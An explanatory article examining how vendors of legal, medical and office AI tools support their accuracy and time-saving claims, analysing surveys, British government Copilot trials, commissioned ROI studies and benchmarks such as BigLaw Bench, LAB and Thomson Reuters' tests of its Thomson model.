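# How far to trust vendor claims about the accuracy and productivity of professional AI tools

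## What vendors claim and what evidence a claim needs

Professional AI tools are software sold for use in a particular profession. Some search case law to answer lawyers' questions, some draft doctors' notes from the audio of a consultation, and others write code. Most run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write fluent replies. Vendors, the companies that make or sell these tools, advertise figures for their accuracy and the time they save. Some of these figures come from questionnaires given to a few dozen users and others from experiments with a control group, but they look alike in an advertisement.

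### Claims in the vendors' words

In July 2026 Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, announced its own language model, Thomson. *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026) gives the model's results under the heading "Thomson Matches the Best. And Beats the Rest." Another of the company's pages, *Retrieval-augmented generation in legal tech* (Ju), says that CoCounsel Legal, the company's AI assistant for lawyers, "benchmarks above 95% accuracy on legal tasks". When Microsoft (2025) launched Dragon Copilot, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, it cited "clinicians reporting five minutes saved per encounter". In October 2026 a smaller company, AI Seer, announced that its citation checker had scored 98% on a legal test.

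Some older claims about legal tools matter more for what follows, because outside researchers later tested the products. LexisNexis, Westlaw's main rival, launched its research assistant Lexis+ AI in October 2023 and promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination, loosely, is something a language model makes up, and judges had already caught lawyers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Serena Wellen, in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, raised the promise to "100% hallucination-free". In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that the technique behind Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of both companies' tools by Stanford University researchers, collected these statements and noted that no vendor had backed them with evidence.

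Elsewhere in the same article, Wellen was more modest, writing "our promise is not perfection" and conceding that no generative AI tool can be right every time. Wellen's British version of the article, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, has nearly the same sentences but omits the words "hallucination-free". By May 2025 LexisNexis (2025) was describing its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked" and saying that the product reduces the risk of hallucination. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots*, from early 2026, likewise says that CoCounsel Legal "dramatically" reduces the risk, but gives no number. As validation, it reports that 85% of the hundred top-ranked American law firms use CoCounsel. That figure is evidence that firms bought the product, and perhaps that they liked it, but readers can't work out an error rate from it.

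### Retrieval-augmented generation

The vendors expect so few errors because their tools use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose a lawyer asks in what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That will probably work for so famous a case, but for an obscure one the model may give a plausible year that is wrong. A RAG system first searches a legal database and retrieves the record of the case. It then gives the record and the question to the language model, which generates its answer from the record.

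With RAG, the search may fetch the wrong document, or the model may misread the right one. Shang Gao, a Thomson Reuters scientist whom Ju quotes, says that bad retrieval can be as harmful as letting the model rely on its memory, or worse. Legal search is unusually hard because a passage that closely matches the question may come from the wrong state or an overturned ruling, and there may be no document that settles a new question. RAG is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but a vendor has to measure how many remain.

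### Two kinds of claim and what each needs

An accuracy claim is about how often a tool's output is right, and a productivity claim is about how much time or money the tool saves. A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a lawyer has to check every sentence of a mostly correct memo, the checking may take as much time as the tool saved on drafting.

Either kind of claim means little until the reader knows six things, which the table fills in for two of the claims above.

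| | "Above 95% accuracy on legal tasks" | "Five minutes saved per encounter" |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Four skills: extracting contract data, reviewing documents, searching a database, summarising | Writing up a patient visit |
| Version | CoCounsel as of October 2024 | DAX Copilot, an earlier product that Microsoft built into Dragon Copilot, as of July 2024 |
| What counts as an error, or a saving | Output that is incomplete, incorrect or misleading beside a lawyer's ideal answer | Whatever the clinician reported |
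| Denominator | 89 to 98 test cases per skill | 879 clinicians at 340 organisations |
| Comparison | None | Not stated, presumably the clinician's memory of working without the tool |
| Source of the data | The vendor's own tests | The vendor's own survey |

The date in the left-hand column comes from Thomson Reuters' *Legal AI Benchmarking* (2024), which has the same four pass rates that Ju's page still showed in late 2026: 98.8%, 96.6%, 95.6% and 90.6%. The last, for summarising, is below 95%. The plain average of the four is 95.4%, which may be what the headline refers to.

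A 2024 dispute showed how much the choice of task matters. The Stanford researchers rated 42% of AI-Assisted Research's answers accurate. Mike Dahn, Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw product management, replied on the company blog Legal Current that internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", and that the researchers had asked kinds of question the company rarely or never sees. Both figures could be honest, since the Stanford questions were hard on purpose and the two teams may have graded differently. But only the vendor knows what its customers ask, so no outsider can check whether the 90% came from a fair sample.

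How a vendor defines an error can matter even more. Read narrowly, LexisNexis's promise about linked citations holds whenever the link leads to a real document. The Stanford researchers pointed out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would pass. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support it. Thomson Reuters executives used the word in two ways. In a December 2023 press release it meant plausible but false responses, while in the interview that produced "nearly zero" it seems to have meant only invented cases, statutes or regulations. If so, "nearly zero" might be true even if the answers were often wrong. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, later proposed replacing "hallucination" with "errors", which seems right, because people often use "hallucination"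 for fabrication alone.

The denominator is the number of cases behind a percentage. AI Seer's 98% is 88 correct out of 90. Another 90 cases of the same sort would probably have given a slightly different score, and a confidence interval is a range that allows for this chance variation. Statisticians construct the usual 95% interval so that, over many repeated samples, 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true rate. For 88 out of 90, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a range of about 92% to 99%. The result is therefore consistent with a tool that errs less than once in a hundred cases and with one that errs once in thirteen. Halving the width of the range takes roughly four times as many cases.

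A tool that produces no hallucinations in testing may still have a hallucination rate above zero. Thomson Reuters' lawyers found no hallucinations among the tests that CoCounsel failed. If the true rate on one skill were *p*, the chance of seeing none in 90 tests would be (1 − *p*)<sup>90</sup>, which drops to 5% only when *p* reaches about 3.3%. So even 90 tests without a hallucination would be consistent with a rate of around 3%. This calculation accounts only for chance, and the rate in real work could be higher if the test questions were easier.

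Claims about accuracy usually compare a tool with a rival product or a human professional. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) examined the comparison behind the claim "Beats the Rest". The company's model, Thomson, came top in three of the seven rows of the benchmark table. It also won a separate test on 53 legal research questions, in which it searched Westlaw and its sister database Practical Law while the rival models searched the open web. The journalist, Bob Ambrogi, remarked that this was less a test of the models than of the libraries behind them. When he asked, the company disclosed that it had also tested four models, including Thomson, with the same access to its content. Thomson scored 0.89, close to the top of a range from 0.81 to 0.91.

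The comparison is harder for productivity because it requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened on the same task without the tool. A doctor who finishes a note in four minutes with an AI scribe cannot also write that patient's note unaided, so nobody can observe the saving directly. Asking doctors how much time they saved means relying on their guess about how long the note would otherwise have taken. Comparing users with non-users can also mislead, because people who volunteer for a new tool may already be faster, or further behind with their notes. A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool, or which tasks do. With enough people, the two groups will on average be alike in everything else, so the group without the tool can serve as the counterfactual.

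Few advertised savings come from such trials. The Lexis+ AI figure of "up to 11 hours per week" comes from a survey of preview users in November 2023, and "up to" means it was the highest answer, not the typical one. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cooper University Healthcare adopts Microsoft ambient AI* reports a saving to two decimal places, 4.15 minutes per patient, from a Microsoft survey of 30 users. Thomson Reuters (2026) advertises the results of a single customer it selected, a law firm that got five times its money back on CoCounsel and doubled its litigation capacity.

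Vendors sometimes base a second estimate on the first. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), a Microsoft executive said that its clinical tools save up to seven minutes per use, enough for five more patients a day. A doctor with twenty visits a day would then save at most 140 minutes. That is 28 minutes for each extra patient, but only if every visit saves the full seven minutes and all the saved time goes to appointments.

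### How far the tester stands from the seller

The data sources in the last row of the table differ in how independent they are of the vendor, and the vendor's own figure is the least independent. For CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters has a team of lawyers write test tasks and an ideal answer to each. A lawyer compares the tool's output with the ideal answer point by point. The team then writes grading instructions so that a language model can score later runs, which cover over 1,500 tests a night. The team may drop a test when its lawyers cannot agree on the answer. No outsider could run as many tests or knows as well how customers use the product. But Thomson Reuters writes the questions, grades the answers and decides which numbers to publish.

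In a commissioned study, the vendor pays an outside party to do the work. Such studies can be excellent, but drug studies funded by a product's maker tend to favour that product. This pattern is known as sponsorship bias, and it probably affects software studies too. The terms of a study therefore matter, especially who may withhold a bad result. Thomson Reuters' *Meet Thomson* says that independent academic benchmarking of the new model is "underway with partner institutions", but the word "partner" leaves those terms unclear.

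A test by consent goes a step further, because an outsider runs and scores it with the vendor's agreement. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) compared four legal tools with a control group of lawyers on seven tasks. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* reported that vendors volunteered and could withdraw after seeing their results, provided Vals AI made the withdrawal public. LexisNexis withdrew, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reported its explanation that a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate", which may well be true. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* presents the study to customers as independent. The scoring was independent, but the only tools scored in the report are those whose vendors chose to stay in after seeing their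 results.

The remaining option is to test without the vendor's consent, where researchers use the product as a customer would and publish whatever they find. The Stanford team did this, pasting more than 200 questions into each chat window by hand. They still needed a login, and Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, granting it only after the team had released its first results.

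Outsiders can also skew a test, for instance by reporting only the questions the tool gets wrong. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing their questions and plan before they know the results, so that anyone can later see what they changed. The Stanford team registered its questions on 22 March 2024, before running them, and reported the one question it had already tried.

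### Why buyers depend on these figures

A law firm or hospital could test a tool itself instead of relying on the advertising, but this is difficult in practice because the products are closed. A customer sees a chat window and learns little about the model or the search system behind it. Testing would help lawyers meet their professional duty, since the New York State Bar Association's task force on AI tells them that they must understand the risks of the tools they use.

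The tools also change often. Alexander and Nodler (2025), who manage reliability testing at Thomson Reuters, write in *From Testcase to Trust* that moving a CoCounsel skill to a different language model "often introduces performance issues". While the company was moving Review Documents, one of the four skills behind the 95% claim, the tool answered a question about a patient's current medicines by listing drugs the patient no longer took and missing the two that were current. Engineers fixed the fault before release, but a buyer who had carefully tested the old version would have had to test the tool again.

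Testing a vendor's accuracy claim also takes a lot of expert time. To check one research answer, a lawyer must read each cited case, find out whether it is still good law and compare it with the sentence it is meant to support. A narrow confidence interval requires checking many answers this way. Paul Weiss, a law firm with over $2 billion in annual revenue, could afford to evaluate the legal assistant Harvey but published no results. Firms without that kind of money have to rely on the vendor's number and whatever outsiders have managed to test.

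## User surveys and commissioned estimates of time saved

Most advertised time savings come from user surveys. A vendor can email a survey to thousands of customers in an afternoon, whereas an experiment takes months and needs people who agree to work without the tool. Few customers have better figures of their own. In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 18% of professionals said their organisations tracked the return on their AI spending, and another 40% did not know whether theirs did.

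### What the vendors' surveys found

Thomson Reuters surveys professionals every year, and the best-known numbers from these surveys are forecasts. Its *Future of Professionals Report* (2024) surveyed more than 2,200 people in law, tax and compliance, who predicted that AI would save them four hours a week within a year and twelve within five years. The company multiplied the four hours by 48 to 50 working weeks to get as much as 200 hours a year, which it valued at nearly $100,000 in extra billing for an American lawyer, or about $500 an hour.

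A year later, the 2,275 people surveyed forecast that AI would save them five hours a week. Thomson Reuters' *The AI Adoption Reality Check* (2025) compares this with the previous year's forecast of four hours, not with the hours people actually saved. It values the forecast savings at $19,000 a year per person and $32 billion a year for the American legal and accounting industries together.

Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April for its *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026). Of these, 74% use AI several times a week, but 91% think their organisations get less out of it than they could. In its press release, *AI is Ready but Firms are Not* (2026), the company blames the organisations: "The technology is ready. The gap is in execution." Respondents partly agree, since the most common reasons they gave for stalled AI plans were missing tools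 (47%) and lack of training (43%). But someone who found the tools disappointing could also have said that their organisation was falling short, so the 91% doesn't show whether the tools or the organisations are at fault. Legal Tech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) pointed out that some of the findings suit the company's own products well. For example, 41% of respondents said they had no access to AI tools built for professional work on verified content, which is how Thomson Reuters describes CoCounsel.

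OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, surveyed 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies about the time AI had saved them. *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that users of the business version attribute "40–60 minutes of time saved per active day" to AI. An active day is presumably a day on which the person uses the tool, so someone who uses it twice a week and saves 50 minutes each time would save only 20 minutes per working day. OpenAI gives no response rate and doesn't explain how it chose the companies or the workers. It did compare the answers with its own usage records, which few surveys can do. People who reported saving more than ten hours a week used eight times as much of the product's computing allowance as people who reported saving nothing. This suggests that the answers are not random, although heavy users could also be more inclined to give the tool credit.

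Microsoft's figure of five minutes saved per encounter also relied on users' own reports, from a survey of 879 clinicians. The company has publicised a British government survey on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. Microsoft's UK news site reported that the tool "saved users an average of 26 minutes per day". In the invitation to its webinar *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, Microsoft promises to explain how departments "achieved" the 26 minutes.

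### Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot

The 26 minutes come from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Twelve public bodies gave out 20,000 licences for a trial from October to December 2024, which had no control group. Towards the end, the organisers surveyed users and received 7,115 replies. Users reported the average time Copilot saved them per day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and took the average. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2025), the government called the methodology "robust".

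The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve bodies, also ran its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for one week in November. For each task they did with Copilot, they recorded how many hours it took and how many they would have expected it to take without Copilot. Of those who received a diary, 32% returned a usable one, for a total of 300.

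The diaries were more informative than the cross-government survey because respondents also reported whether they had used what Copilot produced and whether they would have done the task at all without a licence. If either answer was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2.0 hours per task to 0.6. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour, because people often didn't use the image or wouldn't otherwise have made one. The saving on drafting documents, which people had to do anyway, fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

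The department published savings per task but no daily total. Multiplying each task's average saving by the number of times it appears in the diaries, then dividing by 300 people and five days, gives a rough total of about 55 minutes per person per day, or about 25 after deducting wasted and extra work. The second figure is almost the same as the 26 minutes a day that users reported in the Government Digital Service's evaluation.

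The Government Digital Service presented its average time saving as a finding about productivity. The Department for Business and Trade, by contrast, found no robust evidence that time savings had made anyone more productive, and the six colleagues without licences whom it consulted had noticed no improvement. But productivity was not a key aim of its evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so this reflects a lack of evidence more than it shows that there was no effect.

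The department also had a researcher watch and time eleven officials, six with Copilot and five without, as they did simulated office tasks. A second researcher, who did not know which officials had used Copilot, marked the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Task | Time with Copilot / without (min:sec) | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
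| Writing an email | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries in less than a third of the time. In Excel they were slower and did worse, although the diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were so inaccurate that someone would have had to redo them. The average saving in the diaries for emails was 12 minutes, but the observed emails took under eight minutes to write with or without Copilot.

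The analysts concluded that the observations showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias therefore had only small effects. That seems too generous. The observations contradict the diaries on Excel and slides, and each average comes from two or three people, so one unusually slow worker could account for most of a gap. The observations can therefore neither confirm nor refute the diaries.

A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared Copilot users with staff who had no licence, so nobody had to imagine working without the tool. The 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks. Users reported spending an average of 10 minutes less per task, or 19 minutes less after adjustment for job, grade, age, interest in AI and other differences.

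The 19 minutes is an average over the eight tasks, so it measures something different from the 26 minutes a day. The savings on the separate tasks add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of the users thought they saved more than an hour. The comparison has probably picked up other differences between the two groups. Almost the whole rise from 10 to 19 minutes came from adjusting for interest in AI, so the estimate depends heavily on who takes up a licence.

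### Commissioned return-on-investment studies

Vendors pay outside firms to estimate what the time saved is worth in money. The best-known studies of this kind are the research firm Forrester's Total Economic Impact studies, and Microsoft has commissioned one on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendor gives Forrester the names of customers to interview, and Forrester's analysts ask managers at those companies what changed after they bought the product. The analysts use the answers to construct a "composite organisation", a fictional company that resembles the customers they interviewed. They use a financial model to estimate the product's costs and benefits for that company, usually over three years. Forrester keeps editorial control, although the vendor reviews the study before publication.

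An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose the managers estimate that the tool saves each user 100 hours a year. The composite company has 1,000 users whose time costs $50 an hour, so the saving is worth $5 million. The analysts assume that staff put only half the saved time to productive use, which leaves $2.5 million, and then subtract 20% of that for risk, which leaves $2 million. Licences and training cost $800,000, so the net gain is $1.2 million, a 150% return on investment.

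If the true saving were 40 hours, the same model would give benefits of $800,000 and a return of zero. The deductions, though they look cautious, all start from the 100 hours, which nobody measured. That figure came from managers at customers the vendor put forward, and a vendor has little reason to put forward a customer that cancelled its subscription.

Some advertised returns come with no calculation that a reader could check. In Ju's *Trusted legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis*, the fivefold return that Thomson Reuters advertises for CoCounsel comes from a remark by the owner of a practice with licences for two lawyers.

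### How self-reported savings go wrong

People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it. Only 2% of respondents to the cross-government survey had never used Copilot, whereas about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, more than a third of the volunteers returned a diary, compared with fewer than a fifth of the staff picked at random.

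Suppose an organisation buys 1,000 licences, and 300 keen users save 30 minutes a day each while the other 700 save five. The true average is 12.5 minutes. If only the keen users reply to a survey, its average will be 30 minutes and its response rate 30%, close to the rate for the diaries. More realistically, 80% of the keen users and 20% of the others reply. The 240 replies of 30 minutes and 140 replies of five then average about 21 minutes, which is two-thirds too high even though every reply is accurate. A larger survey with the same response pattern would give the same average.

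Checking that respondents match the workforce in age or grade won't reveal this problem, since keen and reluctant users can be the same age and grade. If everyone who did not answer the cross-government survey saved nothing, the average over all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes a day. The true average is probably between 9 and 26 minutes.

Even willing respondents have to rely on memory. Few people time their own emails, and respondents to the cross-government survey had to give a daily average towards the end of a three-month trial. A diary helps because the task is recent, but people can still make mistakes when filling it in. They were meant to enter hours, and some evidently entered minutes, which would turn a half-hour saving into 30 hours. The analysts looked for extreme values and removed such entries, but smaller slips would have been harder to spot.

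Respondents can only guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and they can be wrong even about whether it saved them time. In one experiment, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The wording of a question can make this worse. The Department for Work and Pensions asked its users how much time a day Copilot had saved them, which assumes that it had saved some. In the cross-government survey, the lowest option was "none or less than 5 minutes", so users whom Copilot had slowed down could not report a loss. The diaries did allow respondents to report losses, and they recorded some.

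Respondents may also want the tool to look worth its price. When the Department for Work and Pensions surveyed its users in February 2025, their licences were due to end in March, and 77% said they were extremely interested in keeping them. Someone who wants to keep a licence has a reason to choose the higher of two plausible estimates, perhaps without noticing. In a return-on-investment study, the respondent may be the manager who approved the purchase. Staff who fear that AI will replace them could instead understate the time saved, but they are less likely to have volunteered.

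Even if the reported minutes are right, an employer gains only if people do something useful with them, and the Government Digital Service could not establish how its users had spent theirs. In interviews with the Department for Business and Trade, some officials said they used the time for strategic work, and others mentioned training sessions or a lunchtime walk. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of those who saved time said they put it into other work. Records of pay and working hours give a better idea of where the time goes than these self-reports do.

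Lawyers who bill by the hour also bill less for a task when they finish it faster, so to turn 200 saved hours into $100,000, a lawyer has to find 200 hours of new work that clients will pay for. Thomson Reuters conceded in a footnote that lawyers might use the time in other ways.

Finally, forecasts and estimates tend to lose their qualifications as other people repeat them. Croft's *AI to free up 240 hours per year for lawyers, report says* (2025) turned the prediction of five hours a week into a plain statement that professionals using AI "will save five hours per week". The Government Digital Service wrote that users could save 13 days a year if they kept up the same daily saving, but Microsoft wrote that the 26 minutes add up to nearly two weeks saved per person per year. OpenAI wrote that users "attribute" their savings to AI, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an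 Hour a Day on Average* (2025) left that qualification out of its headline.

### What surveys do show

Surveys are good evidence about things people know first-hand, such as whether they use a tool, and can reveal use that company records would not contain. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey, 34% of professionals admitted using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. Where usage logs exist, though, they are better evidence than survey answers. Microsoft's own dashboard recorded an average of 1.14 Copilot actions per licence holder per working day at the Department for Business and Trade. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for a licence holder to save 26 minutes a day.

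People also know whether they are satisfied, and in the British trials most were. Of the diary respondents, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot and under 1% were dissatisfied, although 19% did not answer. In the cross-government trial, 82% said they would not want to go back to working without it. These answers are good evidence that users would miss the tool, which may matter to an employer whether or not it makes them faster.

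Comparisons between tasks are probably more trustworthy than the totals, because enthusiasm inflates all the answers. Diary respondents reported saving a lot of time on drafting and summarising research, but losing time on scheduling meetings. They were less satisfied with Copilot for scheduling and slides than for other uses. Interviewees in legal and policy jobs found it less suitable for their work, where exact wording matters. A buyer could reasonably use these results to decide who should get a licence first, or which tasks to test properly.

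Some benefits would not show up in measurements of time saved. Neurodivergent staff were more likely than their colleagues to recommend Copilot, and the Department for Work and Pensions interviewed a user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder who found it easier to focus in noisy meetings. An official with a hearing disability told the Department for Business and Trade's interviewers that meetings had been exhausting because every one demanded full concentration. With Copilot taking notes, the official could take a sip of water without worrying about missing something.

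## Vendors' own benchmarks and error rates

A survey can show whether people like a tool, but someone has to mark its answers to find out how often they are right. Vendors usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by a fixed method. Unlike a survey, a benchmark doesn't depend on users' memories or enthusiasm. But the vendor chooses how to set it up, and those choices can change a score by more than the real difference between two products.

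### One model, two scores

Harvey sells law firms an AI assistant built on other companies' models. On 9 July 2026 it added GPT-5.6 Sol, then the latest in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Harvey (2026) reported that the model scored 92.7% on BigLaw Bench and 2.5% on the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), both Harvey's own benchmarks.

BigLaw Bench consists of single requests that Harvey's lawyers modelled on entries in lawyers' timesheets. One is to draw up a chronology from five trial exhibits and point out any contradictions. Each task's rubric lists what a good answer must contain and gives each item points according to its importance. Answers lose points for faults such as hallucinations or irrelevant material. The score is the net total divided by the positive points available, so an answer that earns 18 points out of 20 and loses two for an invented fact gets 80%. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024),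 Harvey interprets this as the share of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes. That seems generous, since a lawyer who missed the invented fact might be worse off than with no answer.

When Harvey launched BigLaw Bench in August 2024, its own models led with 74%. By May 2025, Google (2025) was advertising a leading score of 85.02% for one of its Gemini models. GPT-5.5 later reached 91.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a point higher, but with scores this close to the maximum, that difference could easily be due to chance.

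LAB tests agents, programs that let a model work through many steps by itself, opening files and running commands. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) describe a task about the fictional sale of a software company for $458 million. The agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, including eight important contracts. It has to find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger and write a memo on the risks. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine issues that the designers planted in the files. The whole benchmark has 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task.

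An agent completes a LAB task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey reports the all-pass score, which is the share of tasks completed. A rubric pass rate is the share of individual criteria met. Grupen and colleagues defend the all-pass rule by arguing that a memo that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal.

Two outside firms have run LAB on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, and they publish both kinds of score. On 30 October, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first among 33 models, with an all-pass score of 27.1%. Muse Spark Open was second with 25%, GPT-6 Astra got 7.1%, and the last model got 1.7%. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% and that 13 of the 28 models had completed no tasks. The two firms' scores aren't comparable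 because the firms gave the models different tools and used different graders.

| Model and tester | Rubric pass rate | All-pass score | All-pass score expected if 62 criteria were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, Vals AI | 96.3% | 27.1% | 9.7% |
| Grok 4.7, Vals AI | 93.7% | 18.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis | 93.6% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Artificial Analysis | 91.1% | 7.5% | 0.3% |

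The last column comes from simple arithmetic. If a task has 62 criteria and a tool has a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, its chance of meeting all 62 is 0.95<sup>62</sup>, or about 4%. To complete half of such tasks, it would need a 98.9% chance of meeting each one.

Failures on different criteria aren't independent in legal work. An agent that overlooks a contract, for example, will probably fail every criterion about it. Mistakes therefore cluster in some tasks and leave more of the others flawless, which is one reason the actual all-pass scores are well above those expected under independence. Rubrics also vary in length, and short ones are easier to meet in full.

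A tool's rubric pass rate doesn't determine its all-pass score. If ten tasks have equally long rubrics, a tool that does nine perfectly and fails every criterion on the tenth scores 90% on both measures. A tool that misses one criterion in ten on every task also has a rubric pass rate of 90%, but its all-pass score is zero.

The all-pass score is more useful to a firm that wants to delegate a task and send out the result after a quick look. The rubric pass rate is more useful to a lawyer who will check and finish the draft, although it doesn't show how long the checking will take. Finding the two missing points in a memo may require rereading all the contracts.

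The strict rule also has problems. LAB's criteria include formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, so a sound memo can fail over its layout. Mistakes in the test also matter more under this rule. Harvey has since removed 17 impossible criteria from the private tasks. If each was in a different task, 14% of the test was impossible to pass. Language models do the grading, and a grader that wrongly failed one criterion in a hundred would reject a perfect memo with 62 criteria 46% of the time. None of these results includes a score for human lawyers, so it is unclear how often a good junior associate would pass.

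### How Thomson Reuters scored Thomson

Thomson Reuters made many more choices of this kind in its figures for its own model, Thomson. Hron and Schwarz gave Thomson 0.857 on LAB, close behind Claude Opus 4.8 on 0.869. Their table did not name the metric, but these are presumably rubric pass rates rather than all-pass scores, because Opus 4.8 had completed only 7.5% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' test earlier that month. Vals AI also tested Thomson on Legal Research Bench, whose main metric is all-pass. In its table showing how much extra computing had helped, Thomson Reuters instead gave the partial-credit score, which was 78.6% at best.

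Scores also depend on how much computing the model uses. On its product page, Thomson Reuters advertises Thomson as "#1 on the hardest legal benchmark" with a score of 0.352. The benchmark is the hard legal portion of PRBench, a set of 250 professional conversations from Scale AI. Thomson got this score with test-time scaling, which uses more computing on each answer. In the version that Thomson Reuters describes in its technical report, the model writes three answers and then merges them into a fourth. With a single answer it scored 0.316, level with Opus 4.8 (0.315) and below the 0.333 that GPT-5.5 had scored in July. Hron told LawNext that test-time scaling had raised Thomson's average over all the tests only from 0.787 to 0.789, but on PRBench it appears to have put Thomson in first place. Customers would get this benefit only if the product also used test-time scaling on their questions,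 which would take roughly four times as much computing.

A claim to be the best depends on which rivals are in the comparison. Hron and Schwarz wrote that Thomson was competitive with "the strongest frontier models on the market". Their table left out GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had completed almost twice as many LAB tasks as Opus 4.8 in Artificial Analysis' test. It included GPT-5.5, but without the step-by-step reasoning that Gemini and Opus were using. Hron explained that the results with reasoning weren't ready and would be in the technical report, but that report's chart of overall scores still shows GPT-5.5 only without reasoning. The report does include GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in some other comparisons.

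Thomson's other two first places in the July table are also fragile:

- **Long documents.** Thomson beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.753 to 0.750 on an average that included some of Thomson Reuters' own tests. In the technical report, which covers more rivals, GLM-5.2 is ahead with 0.759.
- **Following instructions.** Thomson led with 0.914, the average of two public tests, IFEval and FollowBench. On IFEval it scored 0.899, slightly less than Qwen 3.5, the open model that Thomson Reuters had started from, so its FollowBench score must have been about 0.93. The company had replaced FollowBench's grading procedure with a single rating from a language model. It had also used the same FollowBench examples to monitor Thomson during training.

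Developers who monitor a test score can favour changes that happen to suit those questions. Training on the test itself is worse, because a model can then repeat memorised answers. This can happen by accident when public questions end up in the web text that models learn from. Thomson Reuters gives this as a reason for writing its own private tests, and it is a good reason, but a private test protects only against rivals having seen the questions. Thomson Reuters rewarded Thomson during training for good answers to lawyers' queries and for good research reports, and it uses both kinds of task to compare Thomson with its rivals. It presumably kept the actual test questions separate, but Thomson had still been trained by the company on the kinds of task in its tests, and the rivals had not.

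Some comparisons depend on what the models could search. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM* (2026) quoted Thomson Reuters' head of evaluations as saying that Thomson was "certainly not the leader yet" when it could search only the web. With Thomson Reuters' content, it beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The technical report also includes Opus 4.8, which scored higher than Thomson on legal research in both factuality, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims (0.86 to 0.83), and completeness (0.89 to 0.87). The original Qwen model also scored higher than Thomson on factuality, at 0.85.

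In October, however, the co-head of Thomson Reuters' foundational research said in *Thomson Reuters on why it built a proprietary AI model* (Wilbur, 2026) that Thomson was "first in class by almost 20 points" at linking legal propositions to the right citations. The article doesn't name the test. The claim might refer to a newer version of the model, or to a test in which the rivals had only the web, but as stated it is hard to reconcile with the company's own August figures. The chief product officer added that automatic checking had "largely eliminated the possibility of hallucination", again without giving a rate.

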